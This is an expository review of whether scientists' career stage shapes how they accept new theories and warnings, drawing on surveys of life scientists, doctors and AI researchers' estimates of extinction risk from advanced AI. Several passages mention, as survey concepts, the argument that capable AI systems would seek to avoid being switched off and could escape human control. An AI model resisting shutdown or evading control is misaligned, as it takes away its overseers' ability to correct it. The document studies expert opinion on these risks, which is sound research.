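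Scientists' acceptance of theories may not follow that pattern. American geologists came to accept moving continents within a few years, because the evidence changed and their work depended on the answer. People rarely face such a test of their views on gender roles. Some social attitudes also change quickly. Keskintürk and colleagues note that support for legalising marijuana among American adults rose from about 35% in 2006 to nearly 60% within ten years. Many adults must have changed their minds, because generational replacement alone could not have produced this rise. If a fifth of adults had been replaced in that time, support could have risen by at most 20 points, even if every newcomer supported legalisation and nobody who died had done so.

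It is also hard to tell from panel data who changed. An average shift of 0.1 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved a little, or that a tenth of people moved by one standard deviation and the rest did not move. Keskintürk and colleagues ran a million simulations of the marijuana data. In some of the 911 that fitted best, many people made small changes, and in others, a few people made large ones. In further simulations where they knew who had changed, their method identified only 36% to 61% of those people.

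### Designs that would separate the causes

The simplest improvement is to repeat a survey every few years, not necessarily with the same people, and group the answers by year of entry. If the figure for students who entered in 2020 falls from 55% to 40% as they become faculty, while those who enter later still begin at 55%, aging is the most likely cause. If the figures for all entry years jump together after a discovery, the discovery is probably the cause. A sudden jump is much easier to interpret than the steady trends in the invented table, because aging and generational replacement are both gradual.

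Repeated surveys don't remove selective attrition, since the class of 2020 will have lost many members by 2030. A panel that starts when people enter the field and keeps interviewing those who leave can show whether leavers were originally more or less likely to hold the view. Such panels are expensive, and people drop out of them as well as out of science. Those who completed all three interviews in the General Social Survey's panel were slightly more favourable to marijuana than the public, as measured by the survey's separate samples.

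Comparing papers from different points in one person's career, as Yu and colleagues did, controls for every fixed difference between people, including their talent, their sex and when they entered science. The data are also easy to collect, because the papers already exist. But this method can't show how people who stopped publishing would have changed, or what anyone believed.

None of these methods shows whether young scientists would respond more than old ones to the same information. To test that, a researcher could show the evidence for an idea to a random half of the students and a random half of the faculty in a sample, then ask everyone's opinion some months later. Within each career stage, random assignment makes those who see the evidence and those who don't alike in specialty, country, gender and earlier exposure, apart from chance differences.

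Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose the evidence raises acceptance by ten percentage points among students and five among faculty, and about half of each group accept the idea to begin with. Around 800 students would be enough to detect the effect on students four times out of five. Detecting the difference between the effects on students and faculty as reliably would take about 12,500 people.

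Researchers can't assign careers at random, but they can look for cases where something close to chance decided them. One example is the comparison of applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed funding from the National Institutes of Health, since the two groups were probably much alike. A similar comparison of scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed a permanent post could test whether job security makes people more willing to defend a disreputable idea, as Messeri's account predicts.

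## Whether warnings of danger spread like other scientific ideas

Most of the evidence on career stage and new ideas comes from theories and techniques, which tend to reward the scientists who adopt them, whereas warnings about a field's own subject or products seldom do. Biologists who learned the polymerase chain reaction in the 1980s could do more research than before, but a biologist who accepts that her results might help someone make a weapon may have to drop an experiment, leave a method out of a paper or turn away a collaborator. Few surveys of scientists' responses to such warnings break down the answers by career stage, so the case for applying the earlier findings to warnings rests partly on reasoning about who would lose by accepting them.

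### Who pays for restraint

According to the human capital argument, young scientists learn a new technique first because they have more years in which to benefit from it. If heeding a warning doesn't increase output, a long career ahead is no longer an advantage and can be a drawback. Suppose scientists accept a permanent limit on their methods that cuts their yearly output by 5%. Someone with 40 years left loses the equivalent of two years' work, while someone with five years left loses three months.

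Limits on how to do research burden junior scientists most, but warnings that call for abandoning a subject altogether burden established specialists most. A professor might lose two years of output while retraining, whereas a student who has not yet chosen a subject loses almost nothing. Established scientists may also have to admit that their best-known work was dangerous. But they can drop a project when they like, while a student who refuses an experiment may need a new supervisor.

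The most detailed data on scientists restraining their own research come from a 2007 survey of American life scientists by the US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The survey covered dual use research, meaning work intended for good purposes that others could misuse, in this case for bioterrorism. The two organisations invited 10,000 of the association's members to take part, and 1,570 completed the questionnaire. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2009), 260 of the 1,744 people who answered the relevant question, or 15%, had changed their research because they feared misuse.

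The most common change, limiting conversations about their work, was also one of the easiest to make. About 9% had done this, while 4% had decided against an experiment, 3% had moved away from an area of research and 1% had decided not to submit a manuscript to a journal. At a 2008 biosecurity conference in Budapest, 43 of 59 people polled guessed that fewer than ten American life scientists had taken any such precaution.

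Their mistake is understandable, because scientists rarely publish anything about experiments they decided not to do. Messeri could follow geologists' adoption of a theory through their papers, but researchers studying how warnings spread have to ask people.

Of the respondents who thought their own research had dual use potential, 38% had changed something in response to the danger, compared with 11% of the others. Yet the first group was slightly less keen on more federal oversight, with agreement averaging 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 2.7 for the rest. Almost 90% of all respondents agreed that lead researchers should assess their own projects for possible misuse, but only 26% wanted more federal oversight. Scientists seem more willing to accept a warning when they can decide for themselves what to do about it.

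About 23% of respondents thought funding agencies would be less likely to fund a proposal with dual use potential, while 42% disagreed. Scientists whose jobs depend on the next grant have more reason than tenured ones to keep quiet about the dual use potential of their work.

The survey doesn't show whether junior scientists kept quiet more often, because the National Academies compared answers by type of research and by employer, not by career stage. The questionnaire did record the number of years since each respondent's highest degree (the median was 24), and 1,586 people gave the year of their degree. If the committee had split them at the median, it would have had a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap of about five percentage points in the share who had changed their research.

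The committee wrote in a footnote that little theory explained why scientists' views differ, and the earlier surveys of research ethics it cited gave mixed results. Korenman and colleagues found that neither age nor rank made a meaningful difference to how scientists rated wrongdoing, but Martinson and colleagues found that seniority was relevant to scientists' own conduct.

The figures from the 2007 survey also call for caution, because the organisers could invite only members whose email addresses they had, and people who worried about misuse may have been more willing to reply. The committee treated the results as a source of hypotheses.

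### Livelihoods, politics and late evidence

Warnings can also threaten incomes outside the laboratory. According to Skeptical Science's *How do meteorologists fit into the 97% global warming consensus?*, a 2009 survey of earth scientists found that 64% of meteorologists accepted human-caused global warming, compared with 47% of economic geologists, who study deposits of minerals and fuels. The lower figure may be due to economic geologists' livelihoods or their distance from climate research. If the two specialties also differed in age, the gap between them could be mistaken for an effect of career stage.

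Stenhouse, Maibach and colleagues surveyed professional members of the American Meteorological Society for *Meteorologists' Views About Global Warming*. The best predictor of members' views was how much agreement they thought existed among scientists, followed by political ideology, expertise in climate science and the conflict they perceived within their organisation. Their views could also have influenced how much agreement they perceived, since people who doubt that humans are warming the planet may prefer to think that many scientists agree with them.

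If scientists do rely more on colleagues when they judge a warning, the simplified model of mutual influence described earlier suggests that the gap between young and old would still be ten points. In that model, giving colleagues' opinion a weight of one half doubled the effect of stronger evidence, and a weight of 0.8 would multiply it by five. Opinion about a warning could therefore swing widely in either direction while career stage made the same modest difference.

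In an exploratory survey, Boykoff and Oonk (2020) found broad agreement among American climate researchers that climate change is a pressing issue. Younger respondents were more likely than older ones to be moved to change by an advocate with a smaller carbon footprint. This is evidence about what persuades people to act on a warning they already accept, but it does not show that younger researchers accepted the warning sooner.

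Decisive evidence can win over a theory's opponents, as it did among American geologists in 1966 and 1967. For a warning, such evidence may come only once the harm has occurred. Researchers established the link between smoking and lung cancer around 1950, decades after cigarettes had become popular. The problem is worse for fears of a catastrophe from advanced AI. A warning that nobody can test may remain disreputable for a long time. If Messeri is right that secure scientists lead in adopting an idea until it becomes respectable, they should lead for longer with warnings than with theories.

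It can make sense to act on a warning without believing it. A scientist who thinks a theory has a 10% chance of being right would normally reject it. But if she thinks there is a 10% chance that publishing a method will help someone start an epidemic, she has good reason to consider leaving the method out. In the 2007 survey, the median respondent put the chance that dual use research would facilitate an act of bioterrorism within five years at 10%, though the average was 28%.

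People can also support precautions while doubting the science behind them. Social Science Space describes a survey of engineers and geoscientists in which 41% belonged to groups that wanted action on climate change. One of these groups, 5% of all respondents, doubted the accuracy of the United Nations climate panel's models but still called for regulation. A questionnaire that asked only about belief would have counted them as sceptics.

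### Doctors and changing standards

The fullest evidence by career stage comes from medicine, where doctors regularly learn that a disease is spreading, a treatment carries risks or a familiar drug does not work. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with their age or years in practice. In 32 (52%), doctors with more years in practice did worse on every outcome, and in another 13 they did worse on some outcomes and no differently on the rest. In only one did they do better on every outcome.

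AIDS was a new danger in the 1980s, so doctors who had trained earlier could not have learned about it as students. Three of the surveys, covering 2,744 doctors in total, tested knowledge of the disease or the virus that causes it, and in all three the younger or more recently qualified doctors knew more. Older doctors had no earlier theory of AIDS to defend, so commitment to old ideas probably does not explain the gap. They may have had less exposure to new material, or fewer patients with the disease.

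Other studies examined doctors' views of the risks of their own treatments, a closer parallel to warnings about a field's products. Salem-Schatz and colleagues interviewed 122 surgeons and anaesthetists about when to give blood transfusions and what the dangers were. Those with more years in practice knew markedly less. Because 91% of those approached took part, differences in willingness to take part can't explain much of this result. Ayanian and colleagues asked 1,211 doctors which treatments help patients survive a heart attack. Doctors under forty were less likely to believe in treatments that trials had discredited, such as giving lidocaine as a precaution. They were also more likely to believe in treatments that work, such as aspirin, so they were not simply more sceptical of medicine.

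The size of the difference varied a good deal. Czaja and colleagues surveyed 3,436 doctors about cancer screening that several American medical bodies recommended. Doctors who had graduated more than twenty years earlier had 0.62 to 0.72 times the odds of following the recommendations (the number who followed them divided by the number who did not) that other doctors had. If 70% of the more recent graduates followed a recommendation, 59% to 63% of the older group would have done so. Other gaps were larger. Among 56 family physicians who took a test on high blood pressure, the correlation between scores and years since graduation was −0.55, so years since graduation explained about 30% of the variation in scores, far more than age did among the British scientists who responded to Darwin.

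Not every study found that younger doctors did better. Rhee followed 454 doctors and found that those with 6 to 15 years in practice gave the most appropriate care. Streja and Rabkin found that older doctors were more likely than younger ones to order a recommended urine test for diabetic patients. Choudhry and colleagues, like Rogers, counted studies without weighting them by size. They also treated age and years in practice as interchangeable, and most of the studies they counted can't separate age effects from cohort effects.

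These results show that younger professionals can be quicker to respond to dangers and give up discredited treatments, as well as to adopt new techniques. But the standards in these studies were already official, and a doctor who followed them risked no disgrace. At that stage, the young should lead whether newcomers adopt ideas first or standing matters most. The two views make different predictions about the years before a danger is officially recognized, when a warning is most useful, and the medical studies provide little evidence about those years.

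### Early adoption is no sign of truth

In the early 1960s Nikolai Fedyakin, a little-known Soviet chemist, sealed water vapour in hair-thin glass tubes and found a liquid denser than ordinary water. Boris Deryagin, the renowned director of a Moscow institute, took over the research and became convinced he had found a new, more stable form of water. According to Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020), the British scientist J. D. Bernal called it the most important physical-chemical discovery of the century. In 1969 Ellis Lippincott, an American authority on identifying substances from their spectra, published measurements that seemed to confirm it. His group suggested the water molecules had joined into a network, and named the substance polywater.

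Scientists from several disciplines took up polywater at once. Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, counted 445 publications on it between 1962 and 1974, including those by critics.

| Year | Publications on polywater |
|---|---|
| 1968 | 20 |
| 1969 | 55 |
| 1970 | 132 |
| 1971 | 129 |
| 1972 | 56 |
| 1973 | 13 |
| 1974 | 5 |

Denis Rousseau, a 29-year-old postdoc at Bell Labs, was one of the loudest critics of polywater. He wrung the sweat from his T-shirt after a game of handball, put it in a spectrometer and got a spectrum that matched polywater's. The polywater samples were contaminated water. In October 1973, Physics Today's *Anomalous water* (1973) reported that Deryagin agreed with his former opponents that impurities explained the results.

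In this episode, eminent scientists adopted the idea early, and a postdoc was among the doubters. One case can't establish a rule, though Samuel Warren Carey also championed a false idea, that the Earth is growing, while he was a geology professor.

Young scientists' enthusiasm for an idea doesn't prove that it is right. For example, suppose half of all new ideas are right, and students accept 60% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, while professors accept 40% and 20%. Students would accept more of the right ideas, but an idea that a student accepted would have a 60% chance of being right, compared with 67% for one that a professor accepted.

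Polywater also prompted a false alarm. If it was the most stable form of water, ordinary water might turn into it on contact. The physicist Frank Donahoe wrote in *Nature* in October 1969 that he considered it "the most dangerous material on earth" and that scientists should handle it like a deadly virus until they had established that it was safe. Robert Stromberg, one of Lippincott's collaborators, received letters accusing him of destroying the world. The warning did not visibly slow the research, since publications more than doubled the following year. The warning became moot when experiments showed that polywater did not exist.

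*The Career Consequences of a Mistaken Research Project* (Diamond, 2009) found that scientists who had written about polywater later received fewer citations than those who never had, a small loss worth roughly $13,000 to $19,000 over a lifetime. Writing about polywater did not affect whether they left university employment. Both critics and believers lost citations, though scientists who join such a dispute may differ from those who stay out of it. If the same holds for warnings, a junior researcher who spends two years checking an alarm may lose citations even if she correctly finds that the danger isn't real.

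## Career stage and concern about advanced AI among researchers

AI researchers disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. In October 2023, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compared them with the answers of AI models.

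Career stage can't explain much of a spread that wide. The answers had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. If the junior half of the respondents had averaged five points more than the senior half, career stage would have accounted for

(2.5 / 23)² ≈ 0.012

or about 1% of the variation. A five-point gap would still matter to anyone choosing whom to approach, because it is almost a third of the mean. Only a large survey that records career stage could find it.

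### Who has surveyed the field

The 2023 estimates come from the third round of a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues, and offered each person $50 to take part. The previous round, in the summer of 2022, had 738 respondents from two conferences. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reanalysed the 2022 answers by length of experience. It was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can with their money and careers.

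*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Two newer surveys asked more about worries and arguments than about dates. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) wrote to almost 100,000 authors of recent AI papers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors from a leading machine learning conference.

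| Survey | When | Answers analysed | Response rate | Result by career stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022 | 327 | About 5% of the target group | Not among the ten strongest demographic links |
| AI Impacts, second round | June–August 2022 | 738 | About 17% | Newer researchers more concerned, in the forum reanalysis |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | No significant effect on forecasts of when |
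| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | 4% to 8%, depending on the count | None reported |
| Field | Published January 2025 | 111 | 10% | None reported |

The two newest surveys had the data to compare junior and senior researchers but did not. O'Donovan and colleagues knew which respondents had doctorates (71% did) but tested for differences only by gender, sector and three attitudes. Field knew how many years of experience respondents had but reported it only by profession.

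### When it will come and how bad it will be

Grace and colleagues asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning machines that, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast of 1,714 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, thirteen years sooner than in the 2022 round. Neither time in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on these forecasts. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia did expect HLMI significantly earlier than the others, by eleven years, so an effect of career stage that large would probably have been detected.

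Grace and colleagues reported extinction estimates for several groups, but did not report a comparison by time in the field. The median estimate was 5% in both universities and industry. It was 10% among people who had studied in Asia and 5% among those who had studied in North America or Europe. Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, and those who had thought little gave 5%.

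The forum post compares the 2022 answers of respondents with at most five years' experience to those of respondents with more. It found that the newer researchers thought the risks of HLMI were greater and were more sympathetic to alignment research. Its measures of concern included the share of people who gave at least a 5% chance that HLMI would be extremely bad for humanity and the share who wanted society to invest more in safety research.

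The post charts the gap but doesn't state its size or test it for significance. Its error bars mark one standard error on either side of each share, so bars that look separate can still be weak evidence of a difference. When two bars almost touch, the shares are about two standard errors apart, which is only about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference between them. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

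The samples behind the charts are also small. In 2022 only 149 people answered the general question about extinction, and 162 answered a version about humans being unable to control advanced AI. If half of the 149 were newer researchers, a gap of up to about 16 percentage points between them and the rest could be due to chance. For the broader question of how good or bad HLMI would be, which 559 people answered, the same split gives a margin of about 8 points.

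Other contrasts in the same post give reason for caution. The post reports that researchers who had studied in North America gave significantly higher probabilities of a bad outcome than those who had studied in Europe or Asia, but in a much larger survey a year later, the Asian-educated group had the highest median estimate of extinction. The post also found academics significantly more worried than industry researchers about extinction in general, and less worried about losing control, but in 2023 the medians for the two sectors were the same. These results do not strictly contradict each other, because the post counted people above a threshold while Grace and colleagues compared medians. Still, two contrasts that the post called significant did not appear in the larger survey, and the contrast between newer and older researchers had less support than either.

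The gap in concern, if real, is compatible with the null result on forecasts. Two researchers can agree that HLMI will probably arrive by 2047 while one regards controlling it as ordinary engineering and the other thinks nobody knows how to do it. The usual reasons for expecting older scientists to resist an idea apply more to the claim that AI is dangerous than to predictions of when it will arrive. A professor who has spent thirty years building learning machines loses nothing by expecting them to succeed soon, but may find it hard to accept that their success could be a disaster.

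The 2023 responses could largely settle the question. The median respondent had worked in their main area of AI for five years, close to the dividing line in the forum post. Splitting the 2,637 people who answered one of three versions of the extinction question at five years would give two groups of roughly 1,300, enough to detect a gap of five or six percentage points 80% of the time.

### What a weak correlation can hide

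Michael and colleagues recorded rank directly. Of their 327 respondents, 41% were faculty or senior managers, 23% were junior professionals such as postdocs, 33% were doctoral students and 2% were studying for a lower degree. They counted only respondents who had written at least two papers for the field's main conferences in the previous three years, a requirement that 6,323 people met.

In the survey, 36% of respondents agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 58% agreed that researchers should give significant priority to understanding artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI as capable as people across most intellectual work, though the term was deliberately left undefined in the survey.

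Michael and colleagues then correlated these opinions with respondents' demographic traits. The strongest correlation was −0.25, between working in industry and thinking that private firms have too much influence on the field. The tenth strongest was 0.19, and none of the ten involved seniority, so any correlation between career stage and fear of catastrophe was no stronger than that.

That limit is looser than it sounds. A third of the respondents were doctoral students and 36% of all respondents agreed that a catastrophe was plausible, so a correlation of 0.19 would correspond to a gap of about

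0.19 × √(0.36 × 0.64) / √(0.33 × 0.67) ≈ 0.19

or 19 percentage points, with 49% of doctoral students agreeing and 30% of everyone else. The survey contains a real example. The correlation between belonging to an underrepresented minority and expecting a catastrophe was 0.19, and 53% of minority respondents agreed, 17 points above the overall figure. So the survey excludes a huge difference between students and professors, but not one large enough to matter for outreach. With 134 senior researchers and about 115 students, it could reliably detect only a gap of 17 points or more.

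Michael and colleagues looked for opinions that go together and found one cluster linked to career stage. Researchers with more than twenty publications tended to hold these views, which included thinking most NLP research dubious. The cluster accounted for only 4% of the variation in answers, and fear of catastrophe was not a main part of it. Long experience may make researchers more sceptical of their colleagues' papers without changing how they see the danger of the technology.

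These answers also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released five months after Michael and colleagues finished their survey. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers, from students to tenured academics, about how large language models took over their field. They described sudden realisations and at least one "existential crisis". Such a period effect could have widened, closed or reversed any gap between career stages that existed in the spring of 2022.

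### Who has heard the arguments

In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought more about the subject gave higher estimates of extinction risk, and Field's results are consistent with this. Field asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Among respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Even so, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

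The better someone knew the idea, the less they tended to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks (correlation −0.23) or that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (−0.30). Familiarity was almost unrelated to whether they thought researchers should be concerned (0.09). Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

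Another explanation is that a few unusual people produced the correlation. Ten respondents, about 9%, were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a fellowship programme on AI risk. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. Their work also makes them familiar with the field's vocabulary. If their familiarity with instrumental convergence was two standard deviations above everyone else's, those ten would produce a correlation of about −0.24 even if familiarity made no difference among the other hundred.

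The cause could also run the other way, as Grace and colleagues point out about their own figures, since worried people read more about what worries them. An experiment can avoid this problem. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts, chosen at random. One was by Stuart Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook, on why experts fear that advanced AI will be hard to align. Another came from Bill Joy's essay on the dangers of several new technologies, and a third from Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future of AI. The fourth, a *Wired* news article about preventing malicious use, did not mention AGI or extinction and served as the comparison. Respondents rated nine statements before and after reading.

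Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the different texts had similar effects. Respondents found Russell's the most convincing. The result is weak evidence that arguments do not work, because only 87 people reached the last third of the questionnaire, about 22 for each text. If individual changes of opinion had a standard deviation of 0.8 points on the five-point scale, a text would have had to shift opinion by about two thirds of a point more than the news article for Field to detect the difference reliably. Few people change their opinion that much after reading for five minutes. Testing whether junior researchers respond more than senior ones would have required a far larger sample.

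If hearing the arguments matters, career stage could affect concern indirectly, by affecting who hears them. Many researchers had not heard them in 2022, when Vael Gates interviewed nearly a hundred and, according to the forum post, only 39% knew of AI alignment. Youth alone does not seem to produce concern. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two polls that used the same statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed, and in 2024 about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. However, the students were not AI researchers, and the polls took place a year apart.

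### The dispute over how to ask

O'Donovan and colleagues criticize the AI Impacts surveys for asking researchers to put a probability on extinction. They think this treats researchers as forecasters with special access to the truth, and hides both their uncertainty and the variety of their concerns. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. In their own survey, they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", then read and sorted 3,718 answers.

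Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6% of answers), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Keeping AI aligned and under control made up 4.0% of answers, and existential risk 3.4%. Among researchers who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not think so. Karanam, a member of the team, wrote up the results for a wider audience in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered the title's question with "Our survey suggests not".

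A researcher can give human extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already doing harm. Respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues seem to have thought this way. Asked how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of the eleven. The two surveys measure different things, so both findings could be true of the same people.

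The form of a question also changes the result in less obvious ways. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three areas of risk, out of 24, that worried them most for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often, by 26.8% of the experts, followed by dangerous capabilities at 21.6%. Random choices would give each area 12.5%. These experts were different from O'Donovan and colleagues', and the categories do not match exactly. Still, people who choose three items from a list will mention many things that they would leave out if they could write down only one.

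The probabilities people give can also depend on how the question is asked. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost a million times lower when the question came with examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which answers critics of the surveys, Katja Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would naturally enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Her reply is somewhat persuasive, but it defends the median better than the mean, which depends heavily on the people who gave very high numbers.

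Some critics did not take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined his invitation after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". AI Impacts replies that its invitation did not mention risk, that few people dropped out once they had started, and that respondents who had given the subject little thought gave the same median answer, 5%, as the whole sample. A tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps one in ten non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions, though Grace considers that unlikely.

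Senior researchers may refuse on such grounds more often than junior ones, since someone of Dietterich's standing has less use for $50 than a doctoral student and more reason to worry about lending their name to a survey. In a hypothetical field, 50% of junior researchers and 40% of senior ones give extinction a chance of at least 10%. If 30% of the senior sceptics who would otherwise have replied refuse on principle, and nobody else does, about 49% of the senior replies will come from worried researchers, and the junior lead will appear to be one point instead of ten.

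The two teams also disagree about the response rate to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey. AI Impacts puts it at 4%, while the survey's own team reports 7.6%. The rate depends on which responses are counted. O'Donovan and colleagues sent 99,516 invitations. Recipients started 7,595 questionnaires (7.6%) and finished 5,318 (5.3%), and the team analysed 4,260 (4.3%). By any of these counts, more than nine in ten of the people invited are missing from the results, as are 85% of those AI Impacts reached.

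### Hinton and Bengio

The best-known researchers to become worried about AI are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent people in the field. Both championed neural networks when few others did, and they shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun. In May 2023 Hinton, aged 75, left Google and began to warn that AI might escape human control. Bengio, then 59, began giving similar warnings that spring. Both signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on AI risk in May, and pollsters later put it to voters and Harvard students.

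This appears to be the opposite of what Planck would have predicted. It fits Messeri's account of geology better, because both men had reputations that could survive an unpopular opinion. But their cases are very weak evidence of how career stage affects concern. LeCun had the same award, much the same expertise and a career of similar length, and Field's paper cites him as putting the chance of catastrophe at effectively zero.

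Fame also affects whose change of mind the public hears about. In a hypothetical field of 900 junior and 100 eminent researchers, if 20% of the juniors and 10% of the eminent researchers become worried, there will be 180 worried juniors and 10 worried eminent researchers. If journalists report the views of 1% of the worried juniors and half of the worried eminent researchers, readers will learn of about two juniors and five eminent researchers. Eminent researchers will seem to be leading the change, although juniors are twice as likely to be worried.

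Others had also raised the concern before the two men did. Stuart Russell described the alignment problem in 2014, when he was already a leading figure. Grace and colleagues based survey questions on his description, and 54% of respondents in 2023 called it a very important problem or among the most important in the field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published *Superintelligence* in 2014, was an outsider to machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper, was written partly by doctoral students. Career stage identifies these early advocates no better than it identifies the famous converts.

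Hinton and Bengio's public warnings seem to have had little immediate effect on their colleagues' estimates of the risk. AI Impacts asked researchers the same questions before and after the two spoke out. The median answer to the general extinction question was 5% in both summer 2022 and October 2023, and the mean rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. With only 149 answers in the earlier round, the surveys could have missed a rise of three or four points. On the broader question about the effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which had far larger samples, the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same period, researchers brought their forecasts of HLMI forward by thirteen years, so the events of that year changed their views about timing much more than their views about danger.

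### Which position fits, and what would decide

The surveys fit best with the view that age explains little of what researchers privately believe about advanced AI. Where researchers studied and how much they have thought about the subject predict their estimates of extinction risk at least as well as anything yet known about their careers. It is still quite possible that newer researchers are modestly more concerned, since the one direct comparison points that way and the other surveys don't rule it out. If this gap exists, it is probably closer to five points than to twenty.

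The third view, that standing matters most, has its clearest implications for public advocacy, which none of the surveys measured. An easy first test would be to compare the career ages of the researchers who signed the 2023 statement with those of all authors at the same conferences. The result would deserve somewhat less weight because organisers of such statements tend to approach famous people first.

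A decisive survey would have to record rank, career age and time in AI separately. In the forum post, a physics professor who moved into machine learning three years ago counts as a newcomer. A decisive survey would also have to record where people studied, because in 2023 the median answer among respondents educated in Asia was twice that of the others.

Respondents should give their private estimate of the danger and report what they have done about it, such as signing a statement, raising it in a paper or changing their research. A random third could estimate a probability, another third choose from a list and the rest answer an open question. If junior researchers were more concerned in all three versions, the wording would be unlikely to explain the difference.

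A smaller survey with a higher response rate would be more useful than another mass mailing. Detecting a ten-point gap between two equal groups takes about 390 replies from each, or 780 in all. At a response rate of 15%, that would require 5,200 invitations, and the views of most people invited would remain unknown. At 60%, it would require 1,300. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 to learn how non-respondents differ. At $200 each, 780 replies would cost $156,000, compared with the roughly $100,000 that AI Impacts has spent on rewards.

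If newer researchers gave higher private estimates than colleagues who had studied in the same region and knew the arguments equally well, that would be good evidence for the first view. If the gap disappeared after accounting for education and exposure to the arguments, that would be good evidence for the second. The strongest evidence for the third would be if researchers with and without permanent posts gave similar estimates in private, but those with permanent posts were much more likely to have stated theirs in public.

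## Whether outreach on AI risk should target students

One analysis of a survey hints that newer AI researchers may be a few percentage points more worried about advanced AI than their seniors, but that difference alone is not enough to decide whom outreach should target. Outreach means organised attempts to interest researchers or students in a concern, through talks, courses, interviews or fellowships. Its effect depends on how many people change their minds, what they do afterwards, how soon they do it and how many others they persuade. Students may be easier to persuade, but professors can do more and start sooner.

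### The case for students

An undergraduate who becomes interested in alignment only has to choose different courses and a different thesis, whereas a professor has to give up established work. Over the next forty years, the undergraduate may become a professor, an engineer at an AI company or an official who regulates one.

Students are also easier to reach. They live near one another and join clubs, so one organiser can run a weekly discussion for dozens of them, but usually has to approach busy professors one at a time. Students can influence their teachers, too. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022), faculty often report that their graduate students guide their research.

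### The case for established researchers

Supervisors largely choose what doctoral students work on, so a professor who takes up alignment can start offering it to new students as a thesis topic next month and continue for fifteen years. Professors also review papers and grant applications, sit on hiring committees and advise governments. But an eminent professor can unintentionally keep outsiders away from a subject, as some star life scientists seem to have done.

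AI safety research is also short of senior people. MATS Research, which runs a mentored fellowship for early-career researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They described organisations that had the money to hire promising juniors but too few experienced researchers to supervise them. If each senior researcher can supervise five juniors well and all the seniors are busy, training fifty more juniors adds little until ten more seniors arrive.

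### Gates's interviews with 97 researchers

The most detailed record of outreach to AI researchers comes from Vael Gates, then a postdoc at Stanford, who spoke to 97 of them in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and the other five on recommendation. The interviewees received a cold email, a payment and a video call of 40 to 60 minutes. Their average age was about 31. Of the 97, 38 were doctoral students and only five were associate or full professors.

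Gates asked when, if ever, AI would be able to do all current human jobs, then made two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. For each argument, 55 of the 97 said at some point in the conversation that it was valid. Those who disagreed often replied that engineers would solve such problems during normal development, or would test systems before releasing them.

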